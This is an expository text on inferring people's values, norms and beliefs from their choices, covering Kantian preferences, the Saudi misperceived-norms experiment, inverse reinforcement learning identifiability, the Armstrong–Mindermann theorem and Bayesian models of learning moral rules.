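A person's choice can also depend on what they expect others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
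|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player may defect out of greed, to get 5 instead of 3, or out of fear of ending up with 0. Suppose Ivan cares only about his payoff, while Hana would feel guilt worth 3 if she took advantage of someone who cooperated. Ivan always defects. Hana would get only 2 from defecting against a cooperator, so she would rather cooperate and get 3.

If Hana thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. She therefore cooperates only if p is above one half. If p is 0.3, she defects, as Ivan does. Convincing both of them that the other player will cooperate would change Hana's choice but not Ivan's.

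Experimenters can remove the fear by letting the other player move first. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, asked 136 participants what they would do in six games of this kind. On average, 31 per cent would cooperate if the first player had cooperated, and 6 per cent if the first player had defected. Most would defect even with nothing to fear, but at least a quarter of the choices depended on what the other player had done.

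Participants also cooperated less when they had more to gain from defecting. Fifteen per cent cooperated when defecting against a cooperator would raise their payoff from 45 to 90 points, compared with half when the gain was only from 75 to 80.

### Hidden opinions

People often have to guess what others think, and those others may be hiding it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of what is socially acceptable. If enough people do this, each may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone shares their view, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Kuran describes how many people opposed the late Soviet regime but believed that others supported it.

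Such a situation can look stable and then end suddenly. Suppose ten colleagues all privately dislike a weekly meeting. One will complain whatever the others do. The rest will complain only after at least 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others have done so, respectively. One person complains and nobody joins in. But if one of the two people waiting for two complaints needed only one, that person would speak up, which would be enough for the next person, and so on until all ten had complained. Nobody's opinion of the meeting differs between the two cases, so an observer who took silence as approval in the first case would be wrong about nine people.

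Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found a similar gap in Saudi Arabia between people's private opinions and their beliefs about what others think. In 2017 they brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed, even though the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

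The researchers then told half of the men how many in their session had agreed. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who were not told, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who were. The information raised the rate from 21 to about 33 per cent among men who had underestimated the support, but made no difference among the others.

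Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. In the group that had received the information, 16 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The figures for job interviews were 6 and 1 per cent. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found such jobs.

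The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some of the 1,500 men in a national survey a list of policy positions and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included the statement about women's work and others did not, so the difference in the average count showed what share of men agreed with it, without any man having to admit it. That share was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

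The information may instead have changed the men's own opinions. The researchers did not ask for those opinions again, so they cannot rule this out. But the effect was just as large among men who had already supported women working, which suggests that most of them acted differently because they expected less disapproval. In equation (1), this is a change in B with no change in V.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women who had first heard the result of the national survey, 33 per cent chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

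People can support letting women work without approving of every consequence. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the underestimation of others' support for letting women work among students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's employment affects the family.

The Saudi results also affect how we should read ratings of social norms. If experimenters had paid these men to match each other's ratings, as Krupka and Weber did with their raters, the men would probably have rated women's work as less acceptable than they themselves thought it was. Such ratings could help predict what the men would do, but would misrepresent what they valued.

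### What if everyone did the same?

One person who drops litter in a park does little harm, but the park would be unpleasant if everyone did it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull built this kind of reasoning into a utility function:

U(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here x is the person's strategy, y is the other player's, and π is the person's material payoff. The second term is the payoff the person would get if the other player also chose x. The person's degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0 to 1. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains, someone with κ = 0 is purely self-interested, while someone with κ = 1 makes the choice that would be best if everyone made it. Economists call this moral concern Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow.

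With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, the utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3κ |
| Defect | 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ | 1 |
| Cooperates if | κ is at least 1/2 | κ is at least 1/3 |

Cooperating with a defector requires less morality than cooperating with a cooperator, because it reduces one's actual payoff by only 1 instead of 2. Someone with κ = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a person they expected to defect, but defect against a person they expected to cooperate.

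This can be reconciled with van Leeuwen and Alger's finding that people mostly return cooperation and punish defection, although the two seem to conflict. In their games one player moves first, and a strategy is a plan for both roles. Someone who plans to cooperate when moving first would never have to respond to a defection if the other player had the same plan. The Kantian term therefore gives them no reason to cooperate after a defection, and the model usually predicts that they will cooperate only with cooperators.

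*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the function to large groups. Each consumer imagines that every other consumer switches to the same behaviour with probability κ. Suppose driving to work is worth 10 to a commuter, and each car on the road lowers the payoff of each of 1,000 other commuters by 0.02. A self-interested commuter drives. A commuter with morality κ imagines that driving would add up to 1,000κ other cars to the road, which would lower their own payoff by 20κ, and so leaves the car at home if κ is above one half.

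### Measuring κ

Experimenters cannot measure κ by watching people give money away, because Kantians and altruists can make the same choices. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being the giver or the recipient, and the experimenter doubles whatever the giver hands over. A Kantian gives everything if κ is above one half, and an altruist does the same if they care more than half as much about the other person's money as about their own.

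Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore used games in which both players make decisions, and recorded what each participant expected the other to do. An altruist who moves first considers only how the other player is likely to respond, while a Kantian also considers how they themselves would respond in the other role.

Each participant played 18 games, including trust and bargaining games. The statistical model also allowed for feelings about being ahead of or behind the other player. After excluding 27 participants with extreme estimates, the researchers found a median κ of 0.18 and a mean of 0.24. Both are below the 1/3 needed to cooperate even with a defector in the example above, so Kantian reasoning alone would not make the typical participant cooperate there. Including it still helped the model predict choices outside the data used to fit it.

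In the 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger identified two types of participant, one of which liked being ahead of the other player. In a later revision (2023), they describe two or three types that dislike being ahead, behind or both. All the types in both versions have a Kantian concern, so that finding seems more robust than the rest of the profile.

People also reason this way when they judge others. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2025) cites work by Sydney Levine and colleagues, who asked people about a fisherman using a new hook that would ruin the fishing if many others used it. People found using the hook less acceptable when many others wanted to use it, even though nobody else used it and the fisherman caused no harm. This is good evidence that the question "what if everyone did that?" affects moral judgement, but it doesn't show how much people will give up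 to act on the answer.

### A strategy or a value?

*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that Kantian reasoning has a similar effect to magical thinking, in which people mistakenly believe that their own choice influences the other player's. Someone who thought the other player would copy them with probability κ would maximise exactly the function above. But a Kantian doesn't need this belief, and may cooperate even when certain that the other player will defect.

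The economist John Roemer treats Kantian reasoning as a different way of optimising. In his account, people still want only their own material benefit, but when they consider changing their behaviour, they assume everyone else will change in the same way. Salonia argues that it is simpler to treat the reasoning as part of a person's preferences, and shows that those preferences cannot be about outcomes alone.

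In Salonia's example, two players each choose left, middle or right. Both win a prize if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they get nothing. A fully Kantian player chooses left, because it is the only option that wins if both players choose it.

| What the player expects the other to choose | Chance of winning with left | with middle | with right |
|---|---|---|---|
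| Left or middle, equally likely | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Middle or right, equally likely | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first case, the player chooses an even chance of the prize over a certainty of winning nothing. In the second, they do the reverse. These decisions violate the weak axiom as choices between chances of winning, but they are consistent as choices between actions, because the player wants to do what would work if both players did it.

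The example also shows a weakness in the theory, because the Kantian's choice depends on how the actions are named. If we swapped the names "middle" and "right" for one player only, both players could win by choosing "middle", and the Kantian would no longer have a reason to prefer left. The theory must therefore define what counts as doing the same thing. Salonia proposes that two people act alike when they make equal sacrifices, a definition that does not depend on the names.

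Salonia's view fits better with the distinction between values and strategic considerations, because the Kantian term π(x, x) does not depend on the other player's actual choice. Someone with κ = 1 would act the same way whatever they expected the other player to do, and whether or not anyone was watching. Bénabou and Tirole similarly treat Kantian reasoning as one possible source of a person's intrinsic motivation, separate from their concern for their image. In equation (1), κ therefore belongs in V, while the expectation about y belongs in B.

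Such a value could still have a strategic origin. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree to which people tend to interact with others of their own type. If people meet at random, that degree is zero and evolution favours self-interest. If cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, people who choose as though others would do the same are better off, even if they never think about the advantage.

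## Telling values, norms and strategy apart in choice data

Kantian reasoning, altruism and concern for one's image can all lead someone to cooperate, so an act of cooperation does not show which of them motivated it. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind might not single out one explanation of the choices. More data reduces random error, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict exactly the same choices.

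### Two people who own up

Dora and Emil sometimes make mistakes at work that nobody else would notice. Owning up costs them part of a bonus. Each owns up when

v + γN > cost

Here v is how much the person values honesty and γ is the weight they give to the norm. N is 1 if the person's colleagues approve of owning up, 0 if they have no view, and −1 if they think people should keep quiet.

| | Dora | Emil |
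|---|---|---|
| Value of honesty, v | 4 | 1 |
| Weight on the norm, γ | 1 | 4 |
| Owns up if the cost is below, when colleagues approve | 5 | 5 |
| when colleagues have no view | 4 | 1 |
| when colleagues disapprove | 3 | −3 |

The −3 means that Emil would need a payment of more than 3 to own up.

In an office that approves of owning up, an observer could test Dora and Emil at every possible cost and would find the same limit of 5 for both. That limit is the sum of v and γ, so any two numbers that add up to 5 fit their choices equally well. Noisy choices don't separate v from γ either, because under the Boltzmann formula the probability of owning up depends on v and γ only through their sum.

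The two differ when the norm and the value conflict. If Dora moves to an office that disapproves, her limit falls to 3, which is v − γ. Since v + γ = 5 and v − γ = 3, v = 4 and γ = 1.

This calculation assumes that the disapproval in the new office is as strong as the approval in the old one. If it were half as strong, the same two limits would imply a v of about 3.67 and a γ of about 1.33. The calculation also assumes that the move did not change how much Dora values honesty. Comparing different people in different offices is riskier, because people who value honesty may seek out offices that approve of it, and the comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the norm.

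### What choices leave open when people plan well

In reward learning, a person's series of decisions doesn't identify a unique reward, even if the observer knows that the person follows the Boltzmann formula and knows where each action leads. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because choices depend only on differences in value between the actions available in the same situation, counting their later consequences.

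Kőszegi and Rabin's bonus of 100 for every option on a menu relied on a similar fact. In a series of decisions, the bonus would attract the person to that menu unless the step leading there carried a matching penalty. The reluctant donor's evening is an example.

| Step | Reward, version 1 | Reward, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go out before the solicitor arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in and answer the door | 0 | −5 |
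| Then give | −4 | 1 |
| Then refuse | −5 | 0 |
| Total for staying in and giving | −4 | −4 |
| Total for staying in and refusing | −5 | −5 |

In version 1, the donor dislikes the conversation. In version 2, the donor dreads the doorbell but quite likes giving. Every course of action has the same total in both versions, so the donor makes the same choices.

The change from one version to the other is an example of potential shaping. If we ignore discounting of the future, the general form is

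r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − E[Φ(s′)]

where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. Here Φ is 5 at the door and 0 elsewhere. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a change of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of situations and actions, and proves that the only other freedom concerns events that never occur. If Dora never works in an office that disapproves of owning up, her behaviour puts no limit on what she would feel there.

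A researcher can get a single answer by adding a convention, such as setting the rewards for refusing and for going out to zero. The convention selects version 2 but is no evidence that version 2 is true. This matters because the two versions can make different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the solicitor approaches the donor in the street, where there is no doorbell to dread and crossing the road is worth 0. Version 1 predicts that the donor will cross the road, while version 2 predicts that the donor will give.

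The observer may also not know what the person believes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model omits a relevant part of the situation, the reward it learns can reflect beliefs or constraints. For example, a driver who never takes a toll road might dislike paying tolls, wrongly think the road is closed, or have no means of paying. A model that ignored the last two possibilities would represent the driver as disliking the road in all three cases.

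*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's picture of the world as partly unknown, including its beliefs about cause and effect. The aim is to find the set of actions the agent might take in a new situation, given every picture that fits its past behaviour. Reporting this set is more honest than giving a single estimate, which would hide the uncertainty. If both versions of the donor fit, the observer should report that the donor might give or might cross the road.

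### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All of this assumes the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

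They assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, and so can already predict what the person would do in every situation. Their Theorem 1 states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The one-line proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

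Someone who relies on the wrong goals could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that every policy for acting on the person's behalf does badly under some reward function. Under that function, the policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

One might reply that most of these planners are absurd, and that we should choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose Dora usually owns up to her mistakes but overlooks small ones late on Fridays. Their argument compares explanations like these:

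| Explanation | What Dora wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | honesty | plans well, but is careless when tired |
| Indifferent | nothing | carries out a fixed set of instructions |
| Greedy | to do exactly what she does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | to avoid doing exactly what she does | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | dishonesty | acts as the sensible Dora would if she had the opposite goals |

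Any explanation has to produce Dora's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations each need only a few lines more than that shortest program, so they are among the simplest explanations, provided the programming language can express basic operations briefly.

The reversed explanation needs only two changes of sign. A program that looks for the lowest score on an inverted list is about as short as one that looks for the highest score on the original list, so simplicity gives no good reason to prefer one explanation to the other. More observations cannot help, because both explanations predict everything Dora does.

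Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe this bias fully, we would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. They conclude that classifying behaviour as mistaken requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

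This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can contain more information than the data and still be the shortest way to produce them. A program that calculates the square root of 2 determines every digit, yet it is much shorter than a list of the first million. If Dora's mind pursues honesty and lapses when tired, the shortest program for her behaviour may have the same structure as her mind. The indifferent and greedy explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But this reply doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which could use the same program with the signs changed.

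The theorem doesn't prevent us from predicting behaviour, since all five explanations make the same predictions. It becomes a problem when someone wants to help Dora get what she wants, because an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would help her hide her mistakes. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that the purpose of ascribing preferences to people in this way is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

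The theorem doesn't rule out inferring people's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer goals. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the reversed Dora. It is harder to find an assumption that settles whether someone who gives under pressure is making a mistake or following a norm they accept.

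### What each remedy adds

Researchers can add new kinds of data, new assumptions, or both.

| Remedy | What it separates | What it leaves together | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the audience | concern for image from other motives | values and norms that people follow in private | anonymity removes the concern for image and changes nothing else |
| Offer an exit | willing participation from reluctant compliance | shame and other reasons for leaving | leaving causes no shame |
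| Measure norms separately | values from norms, if the norm varies | values and norms that always favour the same action | values stay fixed while the norm varies |
| Ask for reasons | any motives that people recognise and will admit to | motives that people hide or don't notice | people are sincere and know their own motives |
| Assume good use of limited thinking time | goals from mistakes | values, norms and strategy | the observer knows what thinking costs |

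Suppose Dora will give up to 7 to own up when her manager learns who made the report, but only 5 when the report is anonymous. The difference of 2 measures her concern for her image. The remaining 5 is the sum of v and γ, because she may follow the norm even when nobody can identify her. If she also cares about her self-image, 2 understates how much image matters to her.

Offering people an exit can test whether they want to be in the situation. DellaVigna and colleagues' opt-out box did this, but it had the weakness Bernheim and colleagues identified, which is that a donor ashamed to leave will stay and look willing. A donor who does leave reveals only that staying is worse overall, and may have left to avoid the doorbell, the conversation or the cost of giving.

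Measuring norms solves a different part of the problem. An observer who had ratings of how strongly each office approves or disapproves would not have to assume that one office's disapproval equals the other's approval. But ratings from offices that all approve equally would not help, because v and γ would still appear only as a sum. The observer also needs to know what Dora believes about her colleagues, since she may be as mistaken about them as the men in the Saudi study were about their neighbours.

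We can use people's reasons to distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016), a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may want the host's approval. Dietrich and List point out that we would expect a truthful guest to answer differently depending on which explanation is right.

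Truthfulness has to be assumed, because speech is also behaviour and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. The reversed Dora would say that she values honesty, just as the sensible Dora does. In practice, the shame that makes a donor give can also make the donor claim to care about the charity. It can keep the donor from leaving too, so if the donor's stated reasons and decision to stay both suggest willingness, shame may have distorted both. Agreement between what people say and what they do anonymously is better evidence.

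Resource rationality, the assumption that people use limited thinking time well, restricts the planner. Suppose a shopper looks at three phones and buys the best of them. Looking at another would take effort worth 5 and improve the purchase by 3 on average, so it makes sense to stop. If an unseen phone would have been better by 20, a model that ignored the effort of looking would wrongly infer that the shopper didn't want its features. The assumption also rules out the explanation that the shopper wanted a bad phone but chose against that preference, because someone who wanted a bad phone and used their time well would buy one.

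Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could reinterpret many biases as sensible shortcuts, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This objection applies to versions that ask which behaviour would have been best in our ancestors' environment, but it is weaker against the phone example, where the goals are the shopper's own. More generally, nobody directly observes how much effort thinking takes. A modeller who could assume any amount of effort could make any choice look sensible, just as one who could assume any norm could.

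Other researchers assume a specific bias and estimate its size together with the person's goals. Owain Evans and colleagues have done this for short-sighted planning and for a form of impatience that makes people reverse their plans. The method can work well if people have the assumed bias, but if they have a different one, the estimated goals may reflect its effects.

### Whether motives belong in the theory

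Some economists would not look for motives behind choices at all. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". On their view, a theory inspired by psychology adds something only if it predicts new choices, and economists can then test it with choices.

This is a useful discipline in the case of Dora and Emil. Anyone who says that they have different motives should be able to name a choice on which they would differ, such as whether to own up in the office that disapproves of it. But Gul and Pesendorfer's view also implies that there is no difference between two explanations if no choice could ever separate them, which would make the sensible and reversed Doras the same person.

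Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence and still hold a theory about mental states. Dietrich and List also don't think economists should restrict their evidence to choices, since other sciences have often learned to observe things that were once only theoretical.

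Dietrich and List argue that scientists provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories need, as physicists do with electrons. The best theories of decision-making need something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that these are real mental states. By Dietrich and List's own definition, though, a theory is committed only to what all its acceptable versions have in common. If we have seen Dora and Emil only in the office that approves, all acceptable versions share a total of 5 but nothing about how it divides between values and norms. The argument therefore supports the reality of preferences better than it supports a particular division into values and norms, which needs further evidence.

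*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends a choice-based view without denying that mental states cause choices. In Thoma's example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm before an important meeting on the second day. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a decision theorist has to describe the options in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting and perhaps whether the coffee is running out.

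Thoma argues that people often have no attitudes to options described so finely, and that simpler attitudes, such as liking coffee and wanting to be calm, explain their choices. She therefore treats the detailed ranking as a summary of what a person chooses or would choose. This lets the same theory apply to people who choose by habit, impulse or careful thought, and even to rats and pigeons.

Thoma's argument against treating the preference ranking itself as a mental state is compatible with equation (1). In the equation, the ranking is an output, and mental states such as liking coffee and wanting to be calm are among the values that produce it.

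Philosophers still disagree about whether a purely choice-based theory explains anything. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that such a theory can explain choices by unifying them, without identifying their causes. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference all fail. Even the standard of unification favours including Dora's motives, because a choice-based summary needs a separate limit for each office, while v and γ account for her choices in all three.

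Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that economists already rely on more than choices. If welfare means getting what one chooses, then a black box that picks x over y is better off with x. Most economists would withdraw that conclusion if they learned that the box contained a machine. But someone could build a machine to reproduce any finite set of human choices, so economists cannot tell from choices alone whose welfare to count.

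### Do the added parts improve prediction?

It is fair to test the richer model on new predictions, as Gul and Pesendorfer demand. Adding terms to a model never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, so the richer model has to predict choices outside that data.

An observer could estimate v and γ for Dora and Emil from their choices in the offices that approve or have no view, and then predict their limits in the office that disapproves. Dora's limits of 5 and 4 imply a limit of 3 there, and Emil's limits of 5 and 1 imply −3. A simpler model that gave each person one fixed limit, the average of those observed, would predict 4.5 for Dora and 3 for Emil. If Emil then owned up there at a cost of 2, his choice would fit the simpler model and contradict the one with v and γ.

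Van Leeuwen and Alger's Kantian term passed a test of this general kind, and Krupka and Weber's finding of a fairly constant weight on norms is also encouraging. But each result comes from laboratory games and concerns only one component added to a model. Neither shows how well values, norms and beliefs predict choices when a model estimates all three together.

The new choices also have to come from the right settings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method inferred the wrong weights for one simulated driver, but those weights already predicted the driver's routes perfectly, so more journeys on the same roads would not have corrected them. Adding a road that was fast but used a lot of fuel could have exposed the error.

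## How agents learn values and norms

In equation (2), a person's values change with experience through an unspecified function G. Researchers have proposed specific update rules for several kinds of learning.

| What the learner works out | Data | Update |
|---|---|---|
| How far a rule reaches | examples of violations | Bayes' rule, which favours the narrowest rule that fits |
| How much different people's interests count | others' choices and judgements, and the learner's own attachments | Bayes' rule for other people's weights, then a shift in the learner's own |
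| Which actions or strategies to rely on | what happened afterwards | the estimate moves part of the way towards the latest result |
| Which rules a group follows | how members act, or whom they punish | Bayes' rule, or trial and error |

Some of these learners only find out what other people do or approve of, which changes their beliefs B in equation (1). Other learners come to value different things themselves.

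### How far a rule reaches

Someone moves into a shared flat and gets three complaints, for leaving out bread, cheese and leftovers. The house rule might be to put food away, or to put everything away. Suppose the narrow rule forbids 4 acts, and the broad rule forbids those 4 and 4 others.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply Bayesian learning theory to problems like this one:

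P(h | d) ∝ P(h)(1/|h|)^n

Here h is a possible rule, d is a set of n violations, P(h) is how likely the learner thought the rule was before seeing the violations, and |h| is the number of acts the rule forbids. The formula applies to rules that cover all n violations, and the learner rejects any rule that misses one.

The probability of these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad rule. If the newcomer thought the two rules equally likely at first, the narrow one is now 8 times as likely as the broad one. Each further complaint about food would double those odds, but a single complaint about a mug would eliminate the narrow rule.

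Psychologists call this the size principle, and use it to explain how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" applied to three dogs and no other animal can infer that it doesn't mean "animal". The principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids. If the newcomer only ever leaves out food, every complaint will be about food under either rule, so the complaints are no evidence for the narrow one.

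Nichols and colleagues use the principle to explain why many moral rules forbid causing an outcome but don't forbid allowing it to happen. A rule against both covers more cases, so someone who sees only examples of causing should infer the narrower rule. In their experiments, which the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes, participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome. They then judged that other ways of causing such outcomes also broke the rule, but that failing to prevent one did not. Rival theories trace such distinctions to emotion, or to an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

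Participants needed only one example to infer that a rule was about acts, fewer than the size principle alone would predict. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to be about acts because most of the rules they already know are. This expectation raises P(h) for the act-based rule, so someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour would reach 18 to 1 after one example.

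The speed of the inference doesn't show that people learned the expectation, because an innate bias could produce the same starting odds. It would be stronger evidence of learning if people who had just learned several rules against allowing harm expected the next rule to be of that kind. In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives a similar statistical account of how people come to believe that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed.

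Learners also have to work out who a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite a report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists attribute such narrow rules to a tribal bias, in which people automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group. Partington and colleagues tested whether statistical inference could explain these narrow rules instead. In their study, 480 adults and 120 children saw members of one unfamiliar group break a new rule, then judged whether the rule also applied to others.

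Adults and children aged 7 and 8 adjusted their answers to fit the statistical evidence. Children aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Overall, adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would, which is the opposite of what a tribal bias predicts. But participants had no history with these groups, and they might reason differently about a group they already distrusted.

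*Rethinking Norm Psychology* gives a simpler account of how young children enforce norms. Familiar behaviour feels pleasant and unfamiliar behaviour feels unpleasant, so a child may be unfriendly to someone who acts oddly without having inferred any rule. This may explain a good deal of early enforcement. It doesn't explain why adults condemn causing an outcome but excuse allowing it when both behaviours are unfamiliar to them.

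A learner can use the size principle to infer what other people treat as a violation, but not whether they are right to do so. The principle would work just as well for learning a cruel rule. Children seem to learn more than this. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that children as young as six thought it wrong to hit another child even when no rule forbade it.

People also use approval as evidence of what is right. In experiments by Ayars and Nichols (*Rational learners and metaethics*), participants used the level of agreement about a moral claim to infer whether it was true universally or only relative to some group. This is sensible if people have reached their views independently, but less so if they have copied each other or, like the men in the Saudi study, are wrong about what others think.

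### Whose interests count

Much of morality concerns trade-offs between people, such as whether to help a brother or a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how a child might learn to make them. Each person i in their model has a utility function that includes other people's welfare:

U_i = (1 − λ_i)R_i + λ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

R_i is the person's own welfare, λ_i is how much they care about others in general, and α_ij is how much they care about person j in particular. The last of these comes from general principles and personal feeling:

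α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_ip f_p(i, j)

Here f_p is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 otherwise, w_ip is the weight that the person gives the principle, and φ_ij is any feeling for j that the principles don't explain. The principles concern oneself, relatives, one's own group, people with whom one has a cooperative relationship, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. The weight on oneself is 1 − λ_i.

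Suppose Greta gives a weight of 0.4 to her own welfare, 0.3 to her relatives', 0.2 to her group's and 0.1 to everybody's. She can give up 5 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10. Her weighted loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2.

| Who would gain | α | Value of the gain to Greta | Does she help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 | yes |
| A neighbour from her group | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 | no |
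| A stranger from another group | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6 | no |

A child who watches Greta has to infer the weights from her decisions. The model does this with Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each decision given a set of weights. It also assumes that the weights of people in the same group cluster around an average, and estimates that average at the same time. The child can therefore guess how another member of Greta's group would treat a relative without having seen that person decide anything.

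Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner observed up to 2,000 decisions, most of them made by its relatives and its own group, and no two involved the same trade-off. It quickly estimated these agents' weights well, but remained very uncertain about the other group's weights.

So far the child knows only what other people value. In the model, two pressures then move the child's own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call one of them external alignment. The child chooses weights w_p that minimise

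Σ_i α_i Σ_p (w_p − w_ip)²

where α_i is how much the child values person i. This amounts to averaging other people's weights, with the most valued people counting most. Suppose a child values her mother at 0.9 and a teacher at 0.3. If the mother gives relatives a weight of 0.6 and the teacher gives them 0.2, the child settles on 0.5.

Adopting these weights can change whom the child values. If her mother cares about their group, the child starts to care about its other members and then takes on some of their weights. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with nearly the same weights as the caregiver, while those with a weak attachment ended up closer to their group's average. An admired figure with impartial values could shift a whole population toward those values within a generation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a demagogue could narrow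 people's concern in the same way.

Averaging cannot produce values that lie outside the range already present in a society. The other pressure, internal alignment, can. The learner chooses weights that minimise

Σ_i (α_i − Σ_p w_p f_p(i))²

This is the gap between how much the learner values each person, feelings included, and how much her principles alone imply. If Greta falls in love with the stranger, her principles still give him 0.1, but her feelings might add 0.5. She can narrow the gap by giving everybody more weight, which also raises her concern for people she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck's friendship with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with.

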